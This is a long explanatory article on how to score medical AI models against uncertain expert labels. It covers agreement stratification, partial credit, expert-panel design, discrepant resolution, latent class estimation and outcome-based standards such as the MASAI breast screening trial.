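*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting scores separately by how strongly the experts agreed. If three of five radiologists see a fracture and two don't, another similar radiologist has about a 60 percent chance of siding with the majority. Skill makes little difference to the score on such cases, because nobody can be expected to score much above 60 percent and tossing a coin would score about 50 percent.

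The test used 500 CheXpert X-rays that a panel of five radiologists had labeled by hand, whereas software labeled most of the collection. Three other radiologists provided the human baseline. They matched the panel's majority label about 63 percent of the time when the panel had split three to two, and about 95 percent when it was unanimous.

Splitting the cases this way exposed weak models. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and precision into one number that is low if either is low.

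| Panel's vote on support devices | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Google's Gemini 3 seems slightly better than the radiologists on the disputed images but is far worse on those where all five panelists agreed. The result for enlarged hearts is more striking but less reliable. Gemini 3 nearly tied the radiologists over all 500 images, scoring 0.66 to their 0.68, but scored 0.35 to their 0.70 on the 162 unanimous ones. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the gap depends on a few cases.

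The paper's largest dataset comes from Germany's breast cancer screening program. It has about 200,000 mammograms that two doctors read without AI, with a third opinion where they disagreed. The AI's F1 score was 0.09 below the doctors' on exams where the two doctors disagreed and 0.89 below on exams where they agreed.

This gap is much less informative than it looks. No further doctor had read the mammograms, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from the labels that made up the answer key. Where those labels all agree, the simulated doctor automatically scores a perfect 1.00. The AI differed from the two doctors on about 42 percent of the exams where they agreed with each other. In a screening program, where nearly everyone is healthy, that suggests the AI used a very low threshold for flagging exams. The CheXpert results are better evidence for the method because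 they include three real radiologists.

The paper also offers the rule of thumb that an overall score below 80 percent on a yes-or-no task is not a reliable basis for judging a model. If experts side with the majority 60 percent of the time, a given expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 cases, compared with a 99 percent chance if they do so 90 percent of the time. A score below 80 may therefore reflect disputed labels as much as a poor model.

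The rule is a useful prompt to check the labels, but a score above 80 doesn't mean the test is sound. In the rare-disease example, a model that flagged nobody still agreed with 98.2 percent of the labels. F1 can instead be misleadingly low. When only 1 percent of cases are positive, an expert who sides with the majority 90 percent of the time can expect an F1 of 0.15.

Disputed cases can blur the difference between a weak model and an expert, and stratifying by expert agreement corrects this. But it does little to reveal that a model has overtaken the experts. On unanimous cases the experts score close to 100 percent, so the model can at best tie with them. Its advantage would appear on the disputed cases, where the majority label is least trustworthy.

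### Scoring against a range of diagnoses

Discarding disputed cases wastes information, because a list of what the experts suspected is more informative than a single winning label. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use the whole list. The data were photographs of skin problems, for which each dermatologist had ranked the likely conditions out of 419 possibilities.

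In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Model A's top three diagnoses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and model B's included both. If the evaluator counted only hemangioma as correct, the two models would get the same credit, even though model A had left out the cancer.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the rankings as evidence about how plausible each condition is. A statistical model draws 1,000 sets of plausibilities that fit the rankings. The AI's score is the share of sets in which its top three conditions include the most plausible one. On this case, model B scored 99 or 100 percent and model A scored 52 or 70 percent, depending on which statistical model is used.

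Over the full test set, at least a quarter of cases had no clear leading diagnosis. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to four points between the most and least favorable draws, and the usual single-answer scoring typically overstated accuracy. When models had to name the top two or three conditions as a set, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. A developer choosing between models that are two points apart could easily pick the wrong one.

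The method's weakness is that its results depend on how far the evaluator decides to trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of trust levels, which is more honest than picking one. The method corrects false certainty about the answer key, but a model still gets essentially no credit for naming a condition that none of the six dermatologists listed.

### Measuring the model against the experts' own disagreement

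Another approach is to ask whether the model agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed a measure of this kind, which compares the disagreement between model and experts with the disagreement among the experts. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, use agreement instead. In its simplest form, their measure is:

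relative score = average model-to-expert agreement / average expert-to-expert agreement

The measure is called RPAD for precision and RRAD for recall (or sensitivity). A value above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other.

Two experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 68 percent of cases. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 80 percent, so the ratio of model-expert agreement to expert-expert agreement is 1.18. For a model only as accurate as the experts, the ratio is exactly 1. So if mistakes are independent, a ratio above 1 means that the model is more accurate than the average expert, which raw agreement of 80 percent would not show.

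Kopanichuk and colleagues had seven resident physicians read 360 medical chats and give three diagnoses for each. On the average form of the ratio, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 1.15 for its first diagnosis and 1.16 for whether any of its three diagnoses matched any of the doctor's. Meta's Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92. A more lenient form divides the model's best agreement with any expert by the worst agreement between any two experts. All eight models passed the lenient form on first diagnoses, including three that scored 0.88 on the average form, so evaluators should prefer the average form.

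DeepSeek-V3 may be more accurate than these residents, or it may only give more conventional answers. A model that has learned from thousands of doctors tends toward their consensus, which will match most individual doctors better than they match each other, whether or not it is right. The researchers could have tested which explanation is right by using the half of the chats in which two experts acted out a set scenario. The expert playing the patient knew the disease, so those chats had a right answer that didn't depend on the seven residents.

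The same doubt applies to Lovchinsky and colleagues' finding that their models outperformed the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. They measured closeness to the other experts, which amounts to accuracy only if the experts' mistakes are independent.

These comparisons also leave few usable cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with one dermatologist at a time, which requires labels from three dermatologists on every case. Of 716 such cases in a public collection, all three considered the photographs usable in 318, and the individual diagnoses could be reliably separated in only 78 of those. The dermatologists were less confident about these 78 than about the 240 left out, so the final test set was harder than the original.

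### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical schools dealt with disagreement among experts long before AI evaluators did. A script concordance test describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The candidate rates how the fact changes the case for that option, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). A panel of experts answers the same question beforehand, and each answer usually earns credit in proportion to the number of panelists who chose it. If six panelists chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

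McCoy and colleagues built a public benchmark of 750 such questions for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) and used it to compare ten models with medical students, residents and senior doctors. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), even models built for reasoning scored much lower on these questions than on multiple-choice exams. The models also chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may choose the extreme ratings less often.

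Part of the gap between the models and the residents may come from how each group uses the scale. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every question inflates a candidate's score. A model that avoids 0 misses those points, even if it understands the cases. Evaluators should publish the score of an all-zero strategy next to the models' scores, so that readers can see what score is possible without any medical knowledge.

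Partial credit avoids unfairly marking a defensible minority answer as wrong, but some newer tests don't use it. *ER-Reason* (2025) has 787 questions in this style, drawn from 194 real emergency cases. Two doctors answer each question and a third settles their disagreements, which leaves a single consensus score. With either method, the panel remains the standard. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with an outside reference standard.

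### When every expert is wrong

Suppose a panel is unanimous on 100 yes-or-no cases, right on 90 and wrong on ten. A perfect model disagrees with the panel on those ten. Stratifying by expert agreement puts all 100 cases in the most trusted group, where the perfect model scores 90 percent. Scoring against a range of diagnoses gives about the same result, because no expert suggested the right answer in the ten cases. The experts agree with each other 100 percent of the time and with the model 90 percent, so the model's relative score is 0.90 and it appears to be worse than the experts. Partial credit gives the model nothing on the ten cases, because its answers there received no votes. All of these methods would give full marks to a model that copied the panel, including its ten errors.

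A more sophisticated formula would not fix this, because all of these methods use only the experts' answers and the model's. Distinguishing cases where the model alone is right from cases where it alone is wrong requires evidence other than the panel's opinions, such as a biopsy.

### Signs that a test has reached its limit

Standard metrics may not reveal errors in expert labels. Hardy's *All that Glitters* studied ratings of classroom teaching, on which expert raters were very inconsistent, and found that these metrics could hide both how poor the labels were and how good the models were. Evaluators therefore have to look for indirect signs, none of which is conclusive alone.

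- **Scores stall near the rate at which experts agree with each other.** Experts who are right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82 percent of cases. A model that has reached 82 percent can gain at most eight more points by being right more often.
- **The score is higher than a perfect model could get.** If the labels are about 90 percent accurate, a score of 96 percent means that the model is repeating their mistakes.
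- **The ranking depends on whose labels are used.** When Elangovan and colleagues compared two Gemini models, the older one looked better on the disputed X-rays and the newer one on the unanimous ones.
- **Progress appears only on other tests.** New models keep improving on cases that a biopsy or later event has settled, but not on the expert-labeled ones.
- **More training on the same experts' labels raises only the expert-labeled score.** If accuracy on independently settled cases stays flat, the model is probably learning the experts' habits.
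- **Experts who look again often side with the model.** This is a reason to doubt the labels, but re-checking only the disagreements leaves shared mistakes untouched and biases the corrected score.

A test can reach its limit on one measure and still be useful on another. *RadMatch* (2026) presents software that counts errors in AI-written radiology reports. For significant errors in body CT reports, the software's counts had a correlation of 0.45 with radiologists' counts, while the radiologists' correlation with each other was only 0.40. This comparison can therefore hardly show whether a later version is better. For all errors combined, the software's correlation with radiologists was 0.53 and the radiologists' correlation with each other was 0.69, which leaves room to measure improvement.

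## Building a panel of experts and estimating its error

An evaluator who distrusts the labels and has no biopsy or later event to check them against can ask more experts about each case. A panel can correct a mistake that only one expert makes, but mistakes that the whole panel makes end up in the answer key. Using a panel also makes expert scarcity worse. Labeling each of the 121 patient notes in *CancerGUIDE* three times takes as many labels as labeling 363 notes once. If the labels are right but too few, it is better to label the 363 notes.

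### Choosing the readers

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. To set the right answers, they invited the board-certified ophthalmologists who had been most consistent when grading the same photograph twice. This screens out careless graders, but not those who make the same mistake every time, such as mistaking dust on the lens for a damaged blood vessel. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph independently. If at least half of them thought the patient needed a referral, the photograph counted as positive.

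A model picks up the habits of the people who labeled its training data, so the panel should include experts from elsewhere. Stowell, Kallassy and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Automated echocardiographic left ventricular dimension assessment in dogs using artificial intelligence*, a study of software that measures dogs' hearts on ultrasound. Thirteen veterinary experts from several countries measured each of 100 test images twice, and the average of the 26 measurements served as the standard. The software measured the wall between the heart's two main chambers as about half a millimeter thicker than the standard. But the same 13 experts appear to have labeled 72 percent of the training images, so the test would have missed any habit that all of them shared.

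Panel members shouldn't also serve as the human baseline. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that points out abnormalities in medical images, the FDA asks companies to keep the doctors who set the right answers separate from those whose performance the study measures.

The panel should also work without seeing the model's answers. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025), two senior radiologists read 229 CT scans separately and then resolved their disagreements, with a third radiologist available if they couldn't. The first two saw the software's output only afterwards, when they judged how serious its errors were, and this review did not change the answer key.

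### What voting gains

Suppose three readers are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. The third reader can change the result only when the first two disagree, which happens in 18 percent of cases. An evaluator who calls in the third reader only for those cases gets the same answers from an average of 2.18 readings per case.

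In practice, doctors who learned from the same teachers and textbooks share some of their mistakes. The last column of the table assumes that all the readers learned the same wrong rule for 5 percent of cases. They err independently on the rest, at a rate that keeps each reader's overall accuracy at 90 percent.

| Readers | Majority right, no shared mistakes | Majority right, same mistake on 5% of cases |
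|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 95.0% |

With the shared mistake, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 95 percent however many readers vote, and three readers already achieve most of the possible improvement. Voting lowers accuracy on cases that most experts get wrong. For example, if each reader has a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three has a 35 percent chance.

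### What discussion adds

In a majority vote among three readers, one who spots something the other two missed is outvoted. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much this matters in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Judged by the final consensus, each specialist alone had found between 74.4 and 82.1 percent of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote found 88.1 percent, and the remaining 11.9 percent were identified only in discussion.

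If three readers this sensitive missed cases independently, their majority would find 87 to 89 percent of cases, so these specialists' errors look mostly unrelated. But the specialists never discussed photographs that all three had graded the same, so any mistake they all made went into the answer key, and the comparison can't detect it.

Some of the disagreements came from dust and lens marks that resemble microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. Others came from the grading scale, which did not clearly separate moderate from severe disease until the specialists agreed on finer definitions. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice.

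The better answer key also made it easier to see that the model had improved. The team had started giving it sharper photographs, in which a microaneurysm may fill about seven pixels instead of one or less. They measured the effect by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick eye a higher score than a healthy one. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC by only about 0.01 when measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the answers the experts reached by discussion. The majority vote probably showed a smaller gain because the voters had missed some of the microaneurysms that the model could now detect.

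Discussion takes a lot of expert time, but the team needed it for only about 5,700 images, which it used to tune and test the model. The training set had more than 1.6 million images with labels that took less time to produce.

Other panels have needed discussion for a large share of their cases. In *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists checked 477 patients' chest X-rays for seven conditions and gave matching answers for only 274 patients. A joint re-reading of the other 203 patients' X-rays produced 119 of the 226 abnormal findings in the final answer key, but nobody re-checked the X-rays of the 274 patients.

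Discussion also lets a senior or confident member talk the others out of a correct answer, so evaluators should record everyone's independent answers first. If one person settles disagreements, these records can also reveal whether that person favors a particular expert. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) built software that extracts cancer data from pathology reports. A senior pathologist settled disagreements between two others, and a statistical check found no systematic tendency to side with either.

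| Panel | Cases | How it reached an answer | Disagreement beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweikhard and colleagues | 477 patients' chest X-rays | Two radiologists, then joint re-reading | 42.6% of patients |
| Chow and colleagues | 893 pathology reports | Two pathologists, then a third | Kappa of 0.84 |
| Stowell and colleagues | 100 heart ultrasound images | Average of 13 experts | Typically 1 to 2.5 mm from the average |
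| Nechaev and colleagues | 229 CT scans | Two radiologists, then a third if needed | Not reported |

These rates are not directly comparable. The X-ray figure looks alarming partly because a difference on any one of seven conditions counts as a disagreement about the patient. If disagreements on different conditions were unrelated, two radiologists who agreed on each condition 92 percent of the time would agree on all seven for about 56 percent of patients.

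### Giving the panel better evidence

Krause and colleagues' specialists also looked for swelling at the center of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show swelling well, so they used nearby fatty deposits as a proxy. Before the discussion, some had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the center instead of the one the protocol specified (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Discussion got everyone to apply the same rule, but they still couldn't tell whether the retina was swollen. That requires a depth scan, which the team recommended for future studies.

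A panel can overcome this limit if it sees evidence that the model doesn't, such as the CT scans in the chest X-ray study from the first section. The 2022 FDA guidance lists biopsies, laboratory tests and follow-up examinations among the possible bases for a reference standard.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

The FDA advises against correcting a score by sending a panel only the cases where the model and the existing labels differ. Evaluators may do this when they can't afford a panel for every case. The FDA calls it discrepant resolution (also known as discrepant analysis).

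The example of 220 patients from the first section shows why. Suppose the evaluator uses a perfect reference standard to check the nine cases on which the new test and the older method disagreed, and finds that the new test was right in eight. The evaluator corrects those eight labels and recalculates.

| | Against the older method | After re-checking the nine | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
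| Overall agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Share of positives found | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

All eight corrections favor the new test. The seven patients whom both methods got wrong still count as successes in the table because nobody re-checked them. Re-checking in this way can never lower agreement, whoever does it. Even tossing a coin for each of the nine patients would raise agreement to about 98 percent.

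The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements as well, and to let each error found there stand for the cases that nobody checked:

model errors = errors among disagreements + (agreements / agreements checked) × errors among those checked

If the evaluator re-checks 70 of the 211 agreements, the sample will probably contain two or three of the seven shared mistakes, and each represents about three cases. Finding two gives an estimate of seven model errors and finding three gives ten, compared with a true number of eight. The estimate is rough, but it doesn't systematically favor the model. FDA adds that the re-check must use a real reference standard, since a second flawed method gives little evidence about which answer was right.

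The same bias arises if the model's answer breaks ties between experts or helps decide which cases get a further test. Krause and colleagues avoided this bias in their discussions because the model played no part in choosing the photographs.

### Showing readers the model's draft

Experts can usually correct a completed form faster than they can fill in a blank one, so evaluators short of expert time often have a model write the first draft. But the experts may anchor on the draft and accept answers they wouldn't have given on their own. This can inflate the model's score, because the model is graded against an answer key it helped write.

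In Chow and colleagues' study, two pathologists edited a language model's drafts for all 893 reports. To test for anchoring, they also labeled 196 of the reports without a draft. Agreement hardly changed, with an average difference in kappa of 0.015 and a median of zero over 93 comparisons. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts had not systematically anchored the pathologists.

The result is some evidence against a large effect from the drafts, but kappa measures only agreement, which can stay the same when the answers change. If both pathologists would have written "grade 2" unaided, and both accept a draft that says "grade 3", they agree perfectly either way. The same two people also did both rounds, so they may have remembered some cases. A more direct test would score the model twice on the 196 reports, once against the labels made with drafts and once against those made without.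 A higher score against the first set would estimate how much the drafts had raised the model's measured accuracy. The study's headline accuracy of 92.0 percent relies on the labels made with drafts.

*Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 systematic review of AI for dental X-rays, is stricter and rates a study's reference standard at high risk of bias whenever annotators could see the model's output. A sensible compromise is to use the model's drafts when labeling training data, where some bias is tolerable, and to label the test set without them.

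### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

The panel's own error rate is harder to estimate, because there are no better answers to compare the panel's with. But when several judges label the same cases, the pattern of their agreement gives some information about each judge's accuracy.

Take two experts and a model that judge the same yes-or-no cases, half of them positive. Assume that each judge errs equally often on positive and negative cases, and that their mistakes are conditionally independent. The experts agree with each other on 82 percent of cases, and the model agrees with each expert on 88.4 percent. Let *d* be a judge's edge over a coin toss, calculated as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The agreement formula from the previous section then becomes:

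2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown edges. Writing A₁₂ for the agreement between judges 1 and 2, the solution for the third judge is:

d₃² = (2A₁₃ − 1) × (2A₂₃ − 1) / (2A₁₂ − 1)

For the model, this is 0.768 × 0.768 / 0.64 = 0.9216. Its edge is the square root, 0.96, so its accuracy is 98 percent. The same calculation gives 90 percent for each expert. The evaluator has learned that the model is more accurate than the experts without knowing the right answer to any case, so this method may help correct for expert error.

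The estimate of the model's accuracy is sensitive to small changes in how often the experts agree. It would be 96.6 percent if they had agreed on 84 percent of cases, and 99.6 percent if they had agreed on 80 percent. With 500 cases, chance alone can easily move the experts' agreement by two points. The evaluator also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing, because judges who were right 10, 10 and 2 percent of the time would produce the same agreement rates.

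Philip Dawid and Allan Skene (1979) developed a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It allows any number of readers and answers, and each reader can have different error rates on different kinds of case. Their example was a group of five anesthetists who rated 45 patients' fitness for a general anesthetic. For yes-or-no cases, the method works as follows:

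1. Take the majority vote on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Score every reader against the provisional answers, separately for positive and negative cases, and estimate how common positives are.
3. Use those scores to calculate the probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to the more accurate readers.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new provisional answers, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

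Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose half of the cases are positive, reader A is right 95 percent of the time, and readers B and C are each right 70 percent of the time. If A says positive and the other two say negative, the odds that the case is positive are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78 percent. If only one case in ten were positive, the same three answers would give a probability of 28 percent. Each reader can label only some of the cases, as long as the readers' cases overlap enough, which helps when experts are scarce.

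Siu Hui and Stephen Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two judges can be enough to estimate each judge's error rates if both examine two groups of patients with different rates of disease. An evaluator with only one expert could use the model as the second judge and compare the two at a screening program and at a specialist clinic. The method assumes that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which is often doubtful because patients at a specialist clinic may have more advanced disease that is easier to see.

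| Method | Minimum for yes-or-no cases | Independent observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-judge formula | Three judges | 3 | 3 |
| Hui and Walter | Two judges, two groups of patients | 6 | 6 |
| Dawid and Skene | Three judges | 7 | 7 |

With only the minimum data needed to make the estimates, every observation is used to estimate an unknown and none is left to test the assumptions, so a good fit is not evidence that the estimates are right.

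### When the judges' mistakes are related

All three methods fail if conditional independence doesn't hold. Suppose the model and two experts are each right 90 percent of the time, but the model has learned to copy the first expert. The model agrees with the first expert on every case, and each of them agrees with the second expert on 82 percent of cases. The formula gives 1.00 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 1 for the model, which would mean it is always right.

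Correlated mistakes between the experts bias the estimate in the other direction. If the experts share half of their mistakes, they agree on 90 percent of cases instead of 82 percent, and the formula overestimates their accuracy.

| Situation | | First expert | Second expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the first expert | True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| | Estimate | 100% | 82% | 100% |
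| Experts share half of their mistakes | True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| | Estimate | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.9% |

In the second situation, a model that is clearly better than the experts appears worse than they are. This is likely when the experts have the same training, so a low estimate for the model is weak evidence against it.

A fourth judge can expose some of these failures. If all four judges err independently, the product of the edges for judges 1 and 2 times the product for judges 3 and 4 must equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. If another 90 percent accurate expert joins the copying example, the two sides are 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and 1.00 × 0.64 = 0.64. The mismatch shows that some of the judges' mistakes are related.

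The check cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes. Any two of the three readers who had learned the same wrong rule for 5 percent of cases would agree on 90.5 percent of all cases. A fourth reader like them would agree with each of them equally often, so the two sides of the equation would match. The formula would estimate each reader's accuracy at 95 percent, and an evaluator would calculate that a majority of three is right 99.3 percent of the time, when it is actually right 94.2 percent of the time. Adding AI models as judges does not reliably solve this, because they share errors with each other too.

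Outside evidence is therefore most useful for checking a random sample of the cases on which the panel was unanimous. In this example, about 6 in every 100 unanimous answers would be wrong, so checking 100 of them against biopsies or other strong evidence would almost certainly reveal errors. If the check found none, the evaluator could be fairly confident that the error rate on unanimous cases was below 3 percent.

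Where no such evidence exists, the evaluator should recalculate the estimates under several assumptions about how many mistakes the judges share, and publish the range. The FDA recommends this for all methods of this kind, known as latent class models, because models that fit the data equally well can give very different sensitivities. If the AI model beats the experts under every plausible assumption, readers have some reason to trust the finding.

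### What to report about the panel

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents STARD-AI, the main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic AI. The standard was developed in consultation with more than 240 people, and it adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for researchers to report who annotated the data, what experience the annotators had, and whether they annotated it during patient care or afterwards. Researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it. They should say how they handled unclear and missing answers, and whether the people applying the standard could see clinical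 information or the AI's results. They should also report the time between the AI's test and the reference standard, and any treatment in between, since a patient's condition can change.

FDA's 2022 guidance is not binding, but it is more specific about panels. It recommends that companies report the number of experts, their qualifications, the instructions they received, the patient information they used and any criteria they applied. Companies should also describe how they combined the experts' answers and dealt with inconsistencies.

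The STARD-AI checklist has no item for how often panel members disagreed before settling on an answer. Evaluators should report that figure anyway, along with the share of unanimous cases that anyone checked against other evidence. Publishing each reader's original answers, as Stowell and colleagues did, is better still because others can then combine them differently and see whether the model's score changes.

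## Scoring against later outcomes

A panel can't correct a mistake that all of its members make, but a later event can sometimes reveal it. Suppose an AI model flags a spot on a woman's mammogram, but two radiologists see nothing. A panel of radiologists might also mark the flag as an error. If doctors find a cancer at that spot a year later, that is strong evidence that the model was right.

Every kind of later outcome has a weakness, but outcomes are the main way to correct for expert error, because they can prove a model right where every expert was wrong. They can also help when experts are scarce, since hospitals and cancer registries already record many outcomes.

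| Outcome | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A suspicious scan | Few patients with clear scans have one |
| Cancer that appears between screenings | A scan that looked clear | Takes years, and misses slow cancers |
| Echocardiogram (ultrasound of the heart) | A reading of the heart's electrical signal | A doctor has to order it |
| Death | A prediction of risk | Depends on treatment and luck |
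| Injury crash | A driver or driving system | Rare, and other drivers may cause it |

Some of these still involve opinion, since a pathologist interprets the biopsy and someone measures the echocardiogram, but the opinion is based on better evidence.

### Breast screening

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on old mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. They counted a mammogram as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the US, each country's screening interval plus three months. The model missed a smaller share of cancers than the radiologists who had originally read the images, by 9.4 percentage points in the US and 2.7 in the UK, and also raised fewer false alarms.

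Using old scans avoids the wait for outcomes, but the recorded outcomes depend on the care the women received at the time. If the model flagged something the radiologists had cleared, no biopsy had been done to check it, and a slow-growing cancer could go undetected until after the follow-up ended. The study also couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the model's advice.

Radiologists find it hard to act on an AI program's advice. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a commercial program called Transpara correctly flags about half of interval cancers. If radiologists could act on all of those flags, the number of interval cancers would fall by about half. When radiologists used the program in a Swedish trial called MASAI, the number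 fell by 12 percent.

MASAI was the first randomized trial of AI software in a mammography screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported its final results in *The Lancet* in January. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software marking suspicious areas. About 90 percent of mammograms needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

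The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarizes.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

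The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This rules out a rise that large, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, although the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

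These results are for radiologists working with AI, so they don't show how well Transpara would do alone. Using it to clear low-risk mammograms with no human reader would require a different trial.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that does the patient no good. A biopsy can't reveal overdiagnosis because the tissue is cancer, so a standard based on biopsies rewards a model for finding these cancers.

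The MASAI percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, a net difference of about 65. Some of these extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, in which case AI caught them early. Others might never have surfaced, and the AI group may also have started with more cancers by chance.

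The sensitivity calculation counts all 65 as successes. Without them, the AI group's sensitivity would be 273 of 355, or 77 percent, and its lead over standard screening would shrink from nearly seven percentage points to about three. The number of interval cancers is a fairer comparison because finding harmless tumors doesn't lower it.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular worry. This is reasonable evidence against the worst case, but a slow, harmless cancer may also be small and not have spread. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured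 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Longer follow-up could help. If the women who had standard screening eventually develop the missing 65 cancers, AI was finding them early, and if the gap remains, some were probably harmless. But many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Once the comparison group has AI-supported screening too, its cancer count may catch up just because AI finds similar harmless tumors in those women.

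### Heart disease that doctors can't see in an ECG

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity. Pierre Elias, who led the development of the AI tool EchoNext at Columbia University, says medical schools taught that an ECG couldn't detect structural heart disease, meaning problems with the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Cardiologists' ECG readings would therefore make a poor answer key for detecting it. The developers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million ECGs paired with echocardiograms, which show the heart's structure directly.

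*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of comparing EchoNext with 13 cardiologists on 150 ECGs, using echocardiograms as the truth. The cardiologists saw each ECG with the patient's age and sex, first without EchoNext's prediction and then with it.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
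| Cardiologists with EchoNext | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

The comparison shows that the ECG contains information cardiologists can't reliably extract by eye. It is a poor measure of their ability to diagnose heart disease, since they could not examine the patient or take a history.

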